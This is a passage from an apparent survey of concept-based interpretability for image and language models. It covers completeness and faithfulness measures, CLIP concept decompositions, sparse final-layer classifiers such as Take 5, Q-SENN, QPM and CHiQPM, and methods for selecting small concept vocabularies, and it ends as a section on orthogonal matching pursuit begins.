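Researchers can avoid labels by looking for concepts in the model's own activations, but they then need to know when they have found enough. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed a completeness score for this, which rates a whole set of concepts at once.

Their method divides the network *f* at one layer. Everything after that layer is a function *h*, which turns activations into class probabilities. Each concept is a direction in the activations, and *v*(*x*) lists how strongly each part of the input *x* points in each direction, with weak values set to zero. A further function, *g*, tries to rebuild the layer's activations from these concept scores alone, and the rest of the network then makes its prediction from the rebuilt activations. The completeness of the concepts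 is

η = (max over *g* of P[*y* = arg max *h*(*g*(*v*(*x*)))] − *a*) / (P[*y* = arg max *f*(*x*)] − *a*),

where *y* is the correct class and *a* is the accuracy of random guessing. The score is 1 if the concepts alone allow the network to be as accurate as before, and 0 if they are no better than guessing.

Yeh and colleagues applied this to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% if guessing gives 50%. The first concept covered harsh criticism ("worst", "awful"), the second covered milder complaints ("not", "even", "doesn't"), the third mostly concerned the plot, and the fourth covered praise ("excellent", "perfect"). Adding five phrases typical of harsh criticism to the end of each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, so the network responded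 to that concept. For photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the researchers used 53 concepts, which is more than most people would want to read.

An artificial example shows why they rate concepts as a set. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of *m* concepts are present, and each concept is present half of the time, independently of the others. All *m* concepts together have a completeness of 1. If any one is left out, the remaining *m* − 1 have a completeness of 0, because the missing concept can always reverse the answer. Few real classifiers are this extreme, but the example shows that 90% of the concepts don't always give 90% of the explanation.

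Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit among the concepts. A concept's importance is its average contribution to completeness when added to each possible group of the other concepts. This works for concepts that matter only in combination, which TCAV can miss.

Completeness has two weaknesses as a measure of fidelity. It compares only the accuracy of the two sets of predictions, so an explanation could make different mistakes from the model and still get a high score. It also relies on *g*, which was a neural network with 500 hidden units that no reader sees. A high score shows that the concept scores contain the information, but a person looking at them may be unable to work out the model's answer from them.

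### Concepts that people can tell apart

Concepts that a method finds in the activations may also be hard to recognise. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tried to make them clearer without giving up completeness. They started from an earlier method, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which represents each concept by several directions in the activations instead of one. This allows for variation within a concept, such as wheels seen from different angles.

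MCD divides an image's final features φ into one part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers: φ = φ₁ + … + φₘ + φ(rest). The class score is a weighted sum of the features, so it divides in the same way:

*w* · φ = *w* · φ₁ + … + *w* · φₘ + *w* · φ(rest).

The parts add up exactly to the model's score, apart from any constant, but only because they include the remainder, which has no meaning a reader could use. An explanation is usefully complete only if the remainder is small. In one worked example from Grobrügge and colleagues, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66, which leaves about a third to the remainder.

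Their version, HU-MCD, first cuts each image into objects and parts with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects in images. It then groups the pieces that the network represents similarly. To keep the network from reacting to the blank area around a piece, HU-MCD masks that area inside the network's layers instead of painting over it.

Grobrügge and colleagues tested the result on 41 people. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts it belonged to, with each concept shown as a group of example pieces. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 31% with MCD and 43% with ACE, an older method that also cuts up images. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants said they recognised half of MCD's concepts, but many of those for the same class looked alike, so they couldn't tell which one a region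 belonged to. Even a short list of concepts may be no more informative than a single concept if they all look alike.

The experiment covered ten easily distinguished classes, such as zebras and airliners, and tested whether people could recognise the concepts, not whether they could predict the model's output. The researchers tested fidelity by masking concepts and measuring the drop in the model's accuracy, a method others have since criticised.

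### Describing an image in a few words

CLIP represents images and texts in the same space, which offers a more direct way to get named concepts. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrite an image's vector as a sum of a few word vectors. Their vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, chosen from the most common in a large set of image captions.

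Let *z* be the image's vector and *C* a table with one column for each word or phrase. SpLiCE looks for the smallest number of words whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as the image:

minimise ‖*w*‖₀ subject to *w* ≥ 0 and cos(*z*, *Cw*) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ‖*w*‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights and ε is the tolerated error. Searching every combination of 15,000 words would take far too long, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem with an L1 penalty:

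minimise ‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + 2λ‖*w*‖₁ subject to *w* ≥ 0.

In the main experiments, this gave 5 to 20 words per image. CLIP places images and texts in somewhat different regions of their shared space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from the image and the average word vector from each word. It doesn't allow negative weights, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Most of the concepts in the bedroom explanation, by contrast, had negative weights.

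The method assumes that CLIP combines concepts roughly by addition. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues put one ImageNet picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter. They then approximated the combined image's vector with a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. The best weights were close to one half each, but the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the combined image's vector, so addition is an approximation.

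The short descriptions preserve some of CLIP's abilities well. On photographs of celebrities, replacing the original vectors with SpLiCE's reconstructions lowered the accuracy of recognising gender from 98% to 97% and glasses from 91% to 88%. Deleting the words "eyewear" and "glasses" from the descriptions lowered the accuracy for glasses to 69% but had almost no effect on the accuracy for gender. Descriptions of whole classes also revealed facts about the data. Those of monarch butterflies often included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch photographs in ImageNet's validation set show purple flowers.

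The reconstructed vectors matched the originals poorly, often no better than with a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think that most of what is missing is unrelated to meaning. This can't be the whole explanation, because SpLiCE also lost meaningful details on ImageNet, where many classes are species that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy considerably, but describing a bird as a "red-breasted merganser" doesn't explain why the model recognised it as one.

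Unlike the other methods, SpLiCE describes what CLIP has encoded about an image. A classifier that uses CLIP may ignore most of that information, so the word "grass" in a description of a zebra photograph doesn't mean that grass influenced the classifier's prediction.

### Cutting down the graph of a language model

Explanations of language models also have to balance brevity against coverage, but they start with many more concepts. Researchers express the model's internal activity as features from a large dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder does for images. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, linking the words of the prompt to the active features and those features to the possible next words. Each link shows how much one item contributed to another.

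The full graph is far too large to read. Researchers estimate how much each feature influences the output, both directly and through other features, and delete those with the least influence. They can set in advance what share of the total influence the remaining features must keep, so they know how much they lose at this step. But the dictionary also doesn't reproduce the model's activity perfectly, and the graph represents the difference with unnamed error terms. A smaller graph that keeps most of the full graph's influence may therefore still explain much less of the model.

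### Measuring what a short explanation loses

Most papers measured fidelity in their own way, so their results are hard to compare. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja examined these measures and then applied a new one to seven methods that discover their own concepts.

They reject deletion tests, such as the one Grobrügge and colleagues used, because setting a concept to zero or greying out its pixels may not remove it cleanly, and the altered input may be unlike anything the model has learned from. Accuracy could then drop because the input is unusual rather than because the concept is important.

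Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept's strength in the image by its stated importance for a class and adds up the results, as a reader would naturally do. It then compares these sums with the model's real scores for every class. One of its two error measures converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of their absolute differences. This error is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when no class has a positive probability in both sets.

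To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations of known quality. For the perfect one, they copied the directions and importances from the model's own final layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. With a sound measure, the scores should get worse at each step. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883.

The older measures failed this check. One from a method called ICE gave a perfect result to the explanation with random importances, because it never uses the importances. Yeh and colleagues' approach puts a trained network between the concepts and the model. It matched the model's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the completely random one. The trained network could apparently recover the answer from random directions, so its success revealed little about the explanation.

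Kumar and Ahuja then gave each of the seven methods five concepts per class to explain an object classifier. They used Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about 100 kinds of objects.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | learned dictionary | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | groups of image pieces, several directions each | 0.384 | 99.7% |
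| MCD | groups of features, several directions each | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | non-negative parts of the features | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | non-negative parts, at several levels | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | directions chosen for completeness | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | main directions of variation | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The last two columns show that HU-MCD almost always agrees with the model about the top class, but its probabilities are far from the model's. For example, the model might give "airplane" a probability of 95% while the explanation gives it 57%, which makes a confident decision look like a close one.

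Someone who only wants to know the model's top class might consider this good enough, but a high figure in the last column doesn't show that the importances, which readers use to decide which concepts mattered, are right. The explanation with the right directions and random importances also matched the model's top class for 97.5% of images.

The methods also did poorly on other tasks. For a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's estimate by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

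SURF covers only the model's last layer, and it evaluates every method using a weighted sum, even though some methods were designed to reconstruct features rather than class scores. The test still seems fair to the explanation as people would understand it, because they will probably read a list of concepts with importances as a weighted sum.

The small number of concepts only partly explains the errors. When Kumar and Ahuja allowed more concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four methods improved little or got worse. One likely cause is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. A concept that describes airplanes well can give a meaningless score for a photograph of a chair, and adding more airplane concepts doesn't correct that score.

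HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when both used few concepts, but MCD became more faithful as the number of concepts grew. At least for this classifier, using concepts that people could recognise more easily reduced fidelity only when the list was longer, and fewer people would want to read a longer list.

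## Classifiers that use about five concepts per class

A short explanation of a finished classifier may not match what the classifier does. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the classifier a new final layer in which each class has only a few non-zero weights. A list of these weights is short enough to read and describes the last step of the decision exactly, although the features it lists may still be hard to understand.

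These classifiers usually start with ResNet-50, a common image backbone that turns each photograph into 2,048 features. Its usual final layer for ImageNet connects every feature to every class with about two million weights.

### How a final layer becomes sparse

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the trained backbone and fitted a new final layer to its features. They used the elastic net, a standard method from statistics, which minimises

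*L*(*W*, *b*) + λ[(1 − α) · ½‖*W*‖² + α‖*W*‖₁].

*L* is the prediction error, ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖*W*‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two parts.

Only the L1 part, the same penalty that shortened the bedroom explanation, produces exact zeros. Suppose the error from a single weight *w* is ½(*w* − 0.3)², which is lowest at *w* = 0.3, and let λ be 0.5. The squared penalty alone reduces the weight to 0.2, while the L1 penalty alone reduces it to exactly 0. The squared penalty flattens as the weight approaches zero, so even a slightly useful feature keeps a small weight. Near zero, the L1 penalty still rises by 0.5 per unit of weight, while the error falls by only 0.3 per unit.

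The squared penalty still helps when several features carry nearly the same information. With L1 alone, the fit tends to keep one of them almost arbitrarily, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

A designer can't tell in advance which λ will leave five weights per class. Wong and colleagues therefore wrote a solver, glm-saga, that fits the layer for a series of λ values. It starts with a λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it step by step. At each value, it alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce the error and shrinking them, which sets the smallest to zero. This produces a path of models, from one whose weights are all zero to a dense one. Earlier solvers could not handle a problem as large as ImageNet, but glm-saga computes the path in hours on one graphics processor.

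The designer then picks one model from the path. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for the dense layer. They found that about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate model.

They also tested each layer with only the ten largest weights for each class. The sparse layer's accuracy fell only to 69.8%, while the dense layer's fell to 58.5%. When they deleted those ten weights instead, the dense layer still scored 55.2%, but the sparse one scored 10.8%. A list of the dense layer's top ten features therefore omits other features that together can classify almost as well as those ten.

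Five features per class are too few for this method on ImageNet. In later tests by Norrenbrock and colleagues, a final layer this sparse reached only 58% to 62% accuracy. The backbone had learned features that work in large combinations, and glm-saga adjusts only the final layer's weights and leaves those features unchanged.

### Thirty named concepts per class

Oikarinen and colleagues used glm-saga for their label-free bottleneck model, but they fitted the final layer to concept scores instead of raw features, so each weight connects a class to a phrase. They set α to 0.99, which makes the penalty almost pure L1, and chose λ to leave about 30 weights per class.

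On ImageNet, the model reached 72.0% accuracy. An equally sparse layer on the backbone's unnamed features reached 74.4%, and the original dense model reached 76.1%. Sparsity lowered accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and switching to named concepts lowered it by another 2.4. On Places365, however, the model with named concepts was more accurate than the sparse layer on unnamed features, at 43.7% compared with 38.5%.

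The names make the weights easy to read. "Citrus fruit" counts strongly towards both "orange" and "lemon", while orange colours favour "orange" and yellow colours and limes favour "lemon". The names also let people correct the model by hand. When the model mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight of "a green color" for "grasshopper" and lowered it for "cricket" by the same amount.

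Five such repairs changed only ten of the layer's 4.5 million weights, most of which are zero. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation photographs and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The researchers seem to have chosen the repairs using the same photographs, so the gain on new ones could be smaller.

Some errors could not be fixed this way because the vocabulary lacked the right concept. For example, telling two snake species apart may depend on a fine pattern that is hard to put into words. If concepts don't need names, the network can learn such patterns itself, and the classifier may then need fewer concepts.

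### Take 5: fifty features, five for each class

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, built classifiers that use at most five features per class on average, or an NEC of at most 5. They cite Miller's seven items as the reason for this limit, though Miller's experiments don't support a specific limit for explanations. Their method has four steps:

1. They train an ordinary dense classifier with an extra term, the feature-diversity loss.
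2. They select 50 of its 2,048 features. An adapted version of glm-saga adds one feature at a time, choosing the one with the largest weights across all classes.
3. They run glm-saga on these 50 features and choose a model from the path with at most five weights per class on average.
4. They freeze this final layer and retrain the backbone, so that the 50 features adapt to the classes that use them.

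The diversity loss uses the backbone's feature maps. A feature map is a grid that records how strongly a feature responds at each place in the image, and the average over the grid is the feature's value. The method rescales each map *l* so that its entries add up to 1, then multiplies it by the feature's relative strength in the image and its relative weight for the predicted class. With *ŝₗ*(*i*, *j*) for the result at position (*i*, *j*), the loss is

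*L*(div) = −Σᵢⱼ maxₗ *ŝₗ*(*i*, *j*).

The loss uses only the strongest feature at each position. Suppose two features have maps that each add up to 1 after scaling. If both respond only to the bird's bill, the strongest values add up to 1 and the loss is −1. If one responds to the bill and the other to the wing, they add up to 2 and the loss is −2. Training lowers the loss, so it favours features that respond to different parts of the image. This matters most when a class has only five features, because two that respond to the bill may waste one of them.

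The results on CUB show what the diversity loss and the retraining each contribute.

| Bird accuracy | Dense, 2,048 features | 50 features, before retraining | 50 features, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without diversity loss | 86.6% | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| With diversity loss | 86.6% | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The diversity loss adds 2.2 percentage points before retraining but only 0.6 afterwards, so retraining makes up for much of the benefit missed by omitting it. With the diversity loss, retraining adds 2.3 points.

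Retraining matters far more on ImageNet. The researchers skipped the first step there and started from an existing dense model with 76.1% accuracy. Using fifty of its features, with five per class, gave 44.8% accuracy, and retraining raised this to 72.8%.

Most of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from having only 50 features in total. When the final layer could use all 2,048 features, still with five per class, the retrained models reached 86.5% on birds and 76.7% on ImageNet, about the same as the dense models. But when many features are available, some come to recognise a single class, and a feature that detects only bronzed cowbirds doesn't explain why a bird is a bronzed cowbird.

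With only 50 features, classes have to share them. The 200 bird species have about 1,000 non-zero weights between them, so each feature is used for 20 species on average. On ImageNet, each is used for about 100 classes. Classes can still have different combinations of features, since there are more than two million ways to choose five features out of 50.

### Q-SENN: the same weight for every feature

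A feature shared by several classes can still specialise in one of them. If its weight is 2.0 for one species and 0.3 for another, a stronger response raises the first species' score more, so the feature can still learn to recognise that species. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) therefore allows only three weights: −α, 0 and +α. This α is unrelated to the one in the elastic net. A stronger response then raises the scores of all classes with a positive weight for the feature equally.

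To get these weights, they take the densest solution on the glm-saga path and keep the weights with the largest absolute values (1,000 for the 200 bird species). They set the rest to zero and replace each remaining weight with the average size, keeping its sign. Then they retrain the backbone, refit the final layer and repeat the cycle. Retraining makes the features more general, so a connection that depended on an accidental pattern in the training photographs may no longer be among the largest in the next round.

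Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Without rounding to three weights, the most important feature accounted for 47% of a typical bird decision. Rounding reduced this share to 30%, closer to the 20% that five equal contributions would give. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 85.9%.

The repeated fitting helped most on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species has its own kind of background in training and a random one in the test. The dense model scored 39.4% there, while Q-SENN scored 67.3%, or 63.9% without the repeated fitting. Q-SENN scored 70.0% without the rounding, so equal weights made the model somewhat more dependent on backgrounds.

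### QPM: exactly five features per class

Classes in the Take 5 and Q-SENN models have five features on average, but one class may have two and another nine. Some weights are negative, and each class has its own constant. These differences make two classes hard to compare. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) removes them by giving every class exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, and no constant, so a class's score is the sum of its five features.

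They choose the features and assign them to classes in one calculation, a quadratic program, which means an optimisation problem whose formula multiplies variables together. Let *s_d* be 1 if the model keeps feature *d* and 0 otherwise, and let *w_cd* be 1 if class *c* uses feature *d*. The program maximises

Σ *a_cd* *w_cd* *s_d* − Σ *r_de* *s_d* *s_e* + Σ *b_d* *s_d*.

The first sum favours assigning features to classes they help to predict, because *a_cd* is the correlation between the feature's value and membership of the class. The second penalises keeping two features *d* and *e* that correlate with the same classes, as measured by *r_de*. The third favours features that respond to a small part of the image, which have a high *b_d*. The solution has to satisfy three constraints:

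- Σ_d *s_d* = 50, so the model keeps 50 features.
- Σ_d *w_cd* *s_d* = 5 for every class *c*.
- Σ_d *w_cd* *w_kd* *s_d* < 5 for every two classes *c* and *k*, so no two classes have the same five features.

As in Take 5, the researchers then freeze the assignment and retrain the backbone.

The full program is too hard to solve exactly, so the method adds constraints only where a solution violates them. This takes about four hours for birds and 11 for ImageNet. In a test, spending three days on the stricter problem improved the objective by only 0.5% and did not make the model more accurate.

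Equal-sized sets make some comparisons very simple. QPM's features for "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" are the same except for one on each side, which responds to the head. When one score is subtracted from the other, the four shared features cancel:

score(Rottweiler) − score(Doberman) = *f*(Rottweiler head) − *f*(Doberman head).

In a Take 5 model, the shared features could have different weights for the two breeds, so they would not cancel. The two constants would also affect the result. In QPM, a reader can see that only the head separates the breeds and can predict that the model will confuse them when the head is hidden. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a photograph of a Doberman where this happens.

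Requiring exactly five features per class, instead of an average of five, didn't reduce accuracy. On a dataset of birds, models with exactly five scored 85.1%, compared with 84.3% for models with an average of five. On a dataset of cars, the difference was too small to matter.

Because QPM uses only positive weights, it can't describe a class by the absence of a feature. If every bird but one had a black beak, the shortest description of the exception would be "no black beak", but QPM might have to give "black beak" to all the others instead. Pairs that differ in a single feature are rare, making up about 0.13% of all pairs of bird species, or roughly 26 pairs among the 200 species.

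### CHiQPM: from one answer to a set of answers

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, November 2025) makes pairs of classes that share four features more common. For birds, it finds the 100 pairs of species whose correlations with the features are most similar, then requires the solution to contain at least 100 pairs that share four features. It also sets negative feature values to zero, so a feature can only add to a class score.

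If two species share four of their five features, raising those four doesn't help to separate them, so almost all of the correction during training goes to the fifth. In one calculation, the fifth feature's correction was about 4,000 times larger than a shared feature's. The fifth feature could then come to respond to anything typical of the species instead of one property. An additional loss counters this by favouring higher values for all five features of the correct class and lower values for the rest.

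Norrenbrock and colleagues compared the four designs on the same backbone. The figures for Take 5 differ slightly from those above because the researchers prepared the images differently.

| Model | Features per class | Possible weights | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | any | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Take 5 | 5 on average | any | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 5 on average | −α, 0, +α | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
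| QPM | exactly 5 | 0, 1 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | exactly 5 | 0, 1 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

CHiQPM also arranges its explanation of each photograph as a tree. It sorts each class's features by how strongly they respond in that photograph. Classes that have the same strongest feature as the predicted class share the first branch, those that also have the same second-strongest feature share the next, and so on. In a photograph of a bronzed cowbird with a pale eye, the model found two features common to several black birds, but its red-eye feature hardly responded. The tree therefore leads clearly to a group of black birds, but not to one species.

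A user can stop at any level and take the remaining classes as the answer. On birds, each further level gives a smaller set that is less likely to contain the correct species.

| Strongest features in common | Average number of species | Sets with the correct species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 4.43 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 91.6% |
| 4 | 1.45 | 89.5% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 85.3% |

The researchers use conformal prediction to guarantee a chosen success rate. They set aside ten test photographs of each class for calibration. Each class gets a score based on how strongly the features on its shared part of the tree respond. They find the threshold that the correct class reaches in, for example, 90% of the calibration photographs. For a new photograph, the answer is every class that reaches the threshold. If the new photographs come from the same source as the calibration ones, the answer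 includes the correct class at least 90% of the time on average.

The next table compares the average number of species in these sets with the averages for two standard methods. THR includes every class whose probability exceeds a threshold, and APS adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability is high enough.

| Guaranteed rate, birds | CHiQPM | THR | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
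| 88% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 6.30 |
| 90% | 1.73 | 1.32 | 7.20 |
| 92.5% | 2.94 | 1.67 | 8.54 |
| 95% | 9.05 | 2.41 | 11.3 |

Norrenbrock and colleagues call the size of their sets competitive, which is fair up to a rate of about 90%, but at 95% the sets are almost four times as large as THR's. On ImageNet, CHiQPM's sets averaged 1.10 classes at a rate of 78% and 4.58 at 85%, compared with 1.05 and 1.87 for THR. However, the species in a CHiQPM set resemble one another more than those in a THR set, and the tree shows what they have in common.

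The guarantee covers the average over all photographs, so the rate may be lower for some species. The method also uses the calibration photographs to decide how far up the tree a set may reach. The standard proof doesn't strictly allow this, though the measured rates were close to their targets. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether the features mean anything to people.

### Features without names

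The main objection to all four designs is that their features have no names. Until someone works out what each feature responds to, the features are not strictly concepts, and the explanation for a bird's classification might read "features 7, 12, 23, 31 and 40".

With only 50 features, a person can at least examine each one. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock and colleagues compared features with the attributes that annotators had marked in CUB. Some matched colours, one matched needle-shaped bills, and others matched no particular attribute. They also looked at pictures and found a feature in an aircraft model that responds to planes with four engines.

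*Q-SENN* introduced an alignment score to measure this match. For each feature and attribute, it takes the feature's average value in photographs with the attribute, subtracts the average in photographs without it, and divides the difference by the feature's overall average, measured from its lowest value. The score is the average, over all features, of the result for each feature's best attribute. A score of 2 means that a typical feature is higher by twice its average value when its best attribute is present.

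On birds, dense models scored 1.0, Take 5 models scored 1.9 and Q-SENN scored 2.2. A bottleneck model trained on the bird attributes scored 3.0. Q-SENN scored 3.1 without rounded weights, so rounding seems to have made the match worse. In the later experiments, QPM scored 1.9 and CHiQPM scored 3.8.

CHiQPM scores well on a measure that favours rarely active features. A feature that is either on or off can score at most 2 if it is on in half of the photographs and at most 10 if it is on in a tenth of them. CHiQPM's extra loss lowered the share of non-zero feature values from 39.9% to 22.3% while the score rose from 3.0 to 3.8. Two other ways of making the features sparser gave scores between these two. Norrenbrock and colleagues think the features became less abstract, but part of the gain could come from the measure's bias towards rarely active features.

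Q-SENN can also suggest names for its features automatically. CLIP compares every training photograph with descriptions such as "a photo of a red wing of a bird", and the method picks the description whose similarity rises and falls most closely with the feature. Norrenbrock and colleagues ranked all the attributes in CUB by how well they matched each feature according to the human labels. The suggested name came 43rd on average, compared with about 157th for a random name. Among attributes of the same type, such as wing colour, its average rank was 2.7, compared with 7.3 for a random name.

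A feature's name may be accurate for only some classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues examined the QPM feature that separates the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird by its red eye. For these two species, the feature rose by almost four times its average value when annotators had marked a red eye. Across all birds it was much less sensitive to red eyes, because it also responded to other properties in less similar species, so the name "red eye" would be misleading outside the cowbird comparison. They suspect that most features have one meaning among similar classes and several overall, but they examined only this one in detail.

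The problem is probably worse on ImageNet, where about 100 classes use each feature. One feature for the neck of the black and tan coonhound, for example, also counts towards pandas or bears. Some features may stand for a single property that people have never named but could learn to recognise, such as a pattern on the necks of black birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues cannot yet reliably distinguish such features from those that mix several properties, and they leave tests with people to future work.

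## Choosing a small vocabulary of concepts

Designers can avoid unnamed features by starting from concepts that already have names. A language model can write thousands of them for one task, so the problem is choosing which to keep. Even with a sparse final layer, the vocabulary can contain thousands of concepts, because each class can use different ones.

### Too many subsets to check

Suppose a designer wants *K* concepts for a whole task. For any set *C* of that size, let *c_C*(*xᵢ*) be the scores of its concepts on input *xᵢ*, and let *yᵢ* be the correct label. The best set is the one with the lowest value of

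min over *W* of Σᵢ CE(*yᵢ*, *W c_C*(*xᵢ*)),

where CE is the cross-entropy and *W* holds the weights of the final layer. Finding it by brute force means training a final layer for every possible set. There are about 4 × 10⁹² ways to choose 32 concepts from 10,000, so no computer could try them all. Even the simpler task of approximating one vector by a weighted sum of a few others is NP-hard, as *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) points out. This means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time.

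Ranking concepts individually is fast but tends to pick near-duplicates. If "red bill" is the most useful single concept, "reddish bill" may come second, although it adds almost nothing to the first. A greedy method avoids this by starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the concept that improves the set most. Choosing 32 concepts from 10,000 this way takes about 320,000 comparisons.

### LaBo: distinctive and varied concepts

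LaBo, the method from *Language in a Bottle*, selects concepts greedily for each class. It asks GPT-3 for 500 sentences about the class, splits them into shorter phrases and removes the class names. From these candidates, *S*, it picks a set *C* of *k* concepts with a high value of

*F*(*C*) = α Σ *D*(*c*) + β Σ max cos(*s*, *c*).

The first sum is over the chosen concepts and is higher when they fit few classes. To compute *D*(*c*), LaBo uses CLIP to measure the average similarity between the concept and the images of each class. It rescales these averages to add up to 1 over all classes, then adds up *p* log *p* for the resulting shares *p*. The result is 0 if the concept fits a single class, −0.69 if it fits two equally well and −5.3 if it fits all 200 bird species equally well.

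The second sum adds up the similarity between every candidate *s* and its nearest chosen concept. Once the set contains "red bill", the candidate "reddish bill" already has a close neighbour, so adding it raises the sum very little, while adding "forked tail" raises it more.

The score is submodular, meaning that a concept never adds more to the score of a large set than to the score of a smaller set inside it. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection on a submodular function reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score, provided that adding a concept never lowers the score. *D* is never positive, so LaBo's score meets this condition only after one adds a constant to every concept's *D*. Adding the constant doesn't change which set of a given size is best.

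The guarantee covers only the score *F*, which doesn't measure how well the final layer predicts the labels. A set with 63% of the best score could therefore have close to the best accuracy or much lower accuracy.

The next table gives LaBo's accuracy, averaged over 11 image datasets.

| Concepts chosen per class | One training image per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9% | 79.0% |
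| 5 | 52.5% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 58.0% | 84.7% |
| 25 | 61.7% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 63.0% | 85.7% |

With all the training images, reducing the concepts per class from 50 to five lowers accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. But five concepts for each of the 200 bird classes still add up to a vocabulary of 1,000, and the final layer can connect each class to concepts chosen for other classes. These models are therefore much harder to read than a model with an NEC of 5.

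Careful selection matters most when there is little training data. With 50 concepts per class, LaBo's selected concepts gave 3.8 points higher accuracy than random ones with one training image per class, but only 0.7 points higher with all the images. However, CLIP matched LaBo's concepts to images less accurately. Annotators looked at the ten images that CLIP matched most closely to each concept and marked those that showed it. On average, they marked 14.1% of the images for LaBo's concepts and 22.5% for random ones, probably because distinctive concepts tend to be more specific and CLIP has more trouble recognising them.

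### Thirty-two attributes for 200 birds

LaBo needs at least one concept per class, so its vocabulary grows with the number of classes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, removed this requirement and chose one small set for all the classes together. They also began with a large pool of descriptions from GPT-3. Their method has four steps:

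1. It creates *K* vectors in CLIP's space, without any words attached.
2. It trains these vectors together with a classifier, so that they come to separate the classes well. A penalty keeps them close to the region where the descriptions' vectors lie.
3. It replaces each trained vector with the nearest description that it hasn't used yet.
4. It fits a new linear layer to the CLIP scores of the chosen descriptions.

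The first two steps replace a search over subsets with ordinary training, because the vectors can move gradually. The penalty matters because a vector that separates the classes perfectly is useless if no description is close to it. With 32 attributes, accuracy on CUB was 60.3% with the penalty and 55.9% without it.

| Attributes in total | Accuracy on 200 bird species |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.7% |
| 16 | 48.6% |
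| 32 | 60.3% |
| 64 | 64.3% |
| 200 | 63.9% |
| 400 | 64.1% |

The gains stop at about 64 attributes. LaBo needed 200 concepts to reach 60.9% on the same backbone, so Yan and colleagues came close to that accuracy with less than a sixth as many.

Eight yes-or-no concepts can be combined in 256 ways, in theory enough to give each of the 200 species its own combination. Accuracy with eight concepts is far lower than this would allow because few attributes divide the species evenly, birds of the same species vary, and CLIP's scores are imprecise.

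The selection method made a large difference for birds. Thirty-two attributes drawn at random from the pool reached 40.6% accuracy. Grouping the descriptions into 32 clusters and taking one from the centre of each gave 32.8%, and choosing those with the highest average CLIP scores gave 18.0%. A varied set of descriptions isn't necessarily useful, because many differences between descriptions don't help to tell birds apart. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of 100 more varied kinds of objects, the learned set reached 66.3% and a random one 64.3%.

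A vocabulary of 32 attributes doesn't make the explanation for each species short, because the final layer connects every species to every attribute. That layer has 6,400 weights, compared with about 1,000 in Take 5.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy method from signal processing, where engineers use it to rebuild a signal from a few standard pieces. Here the signal is an image's CLIP vector and the pieces are the vectors of the concepts. The method repeats three steps:

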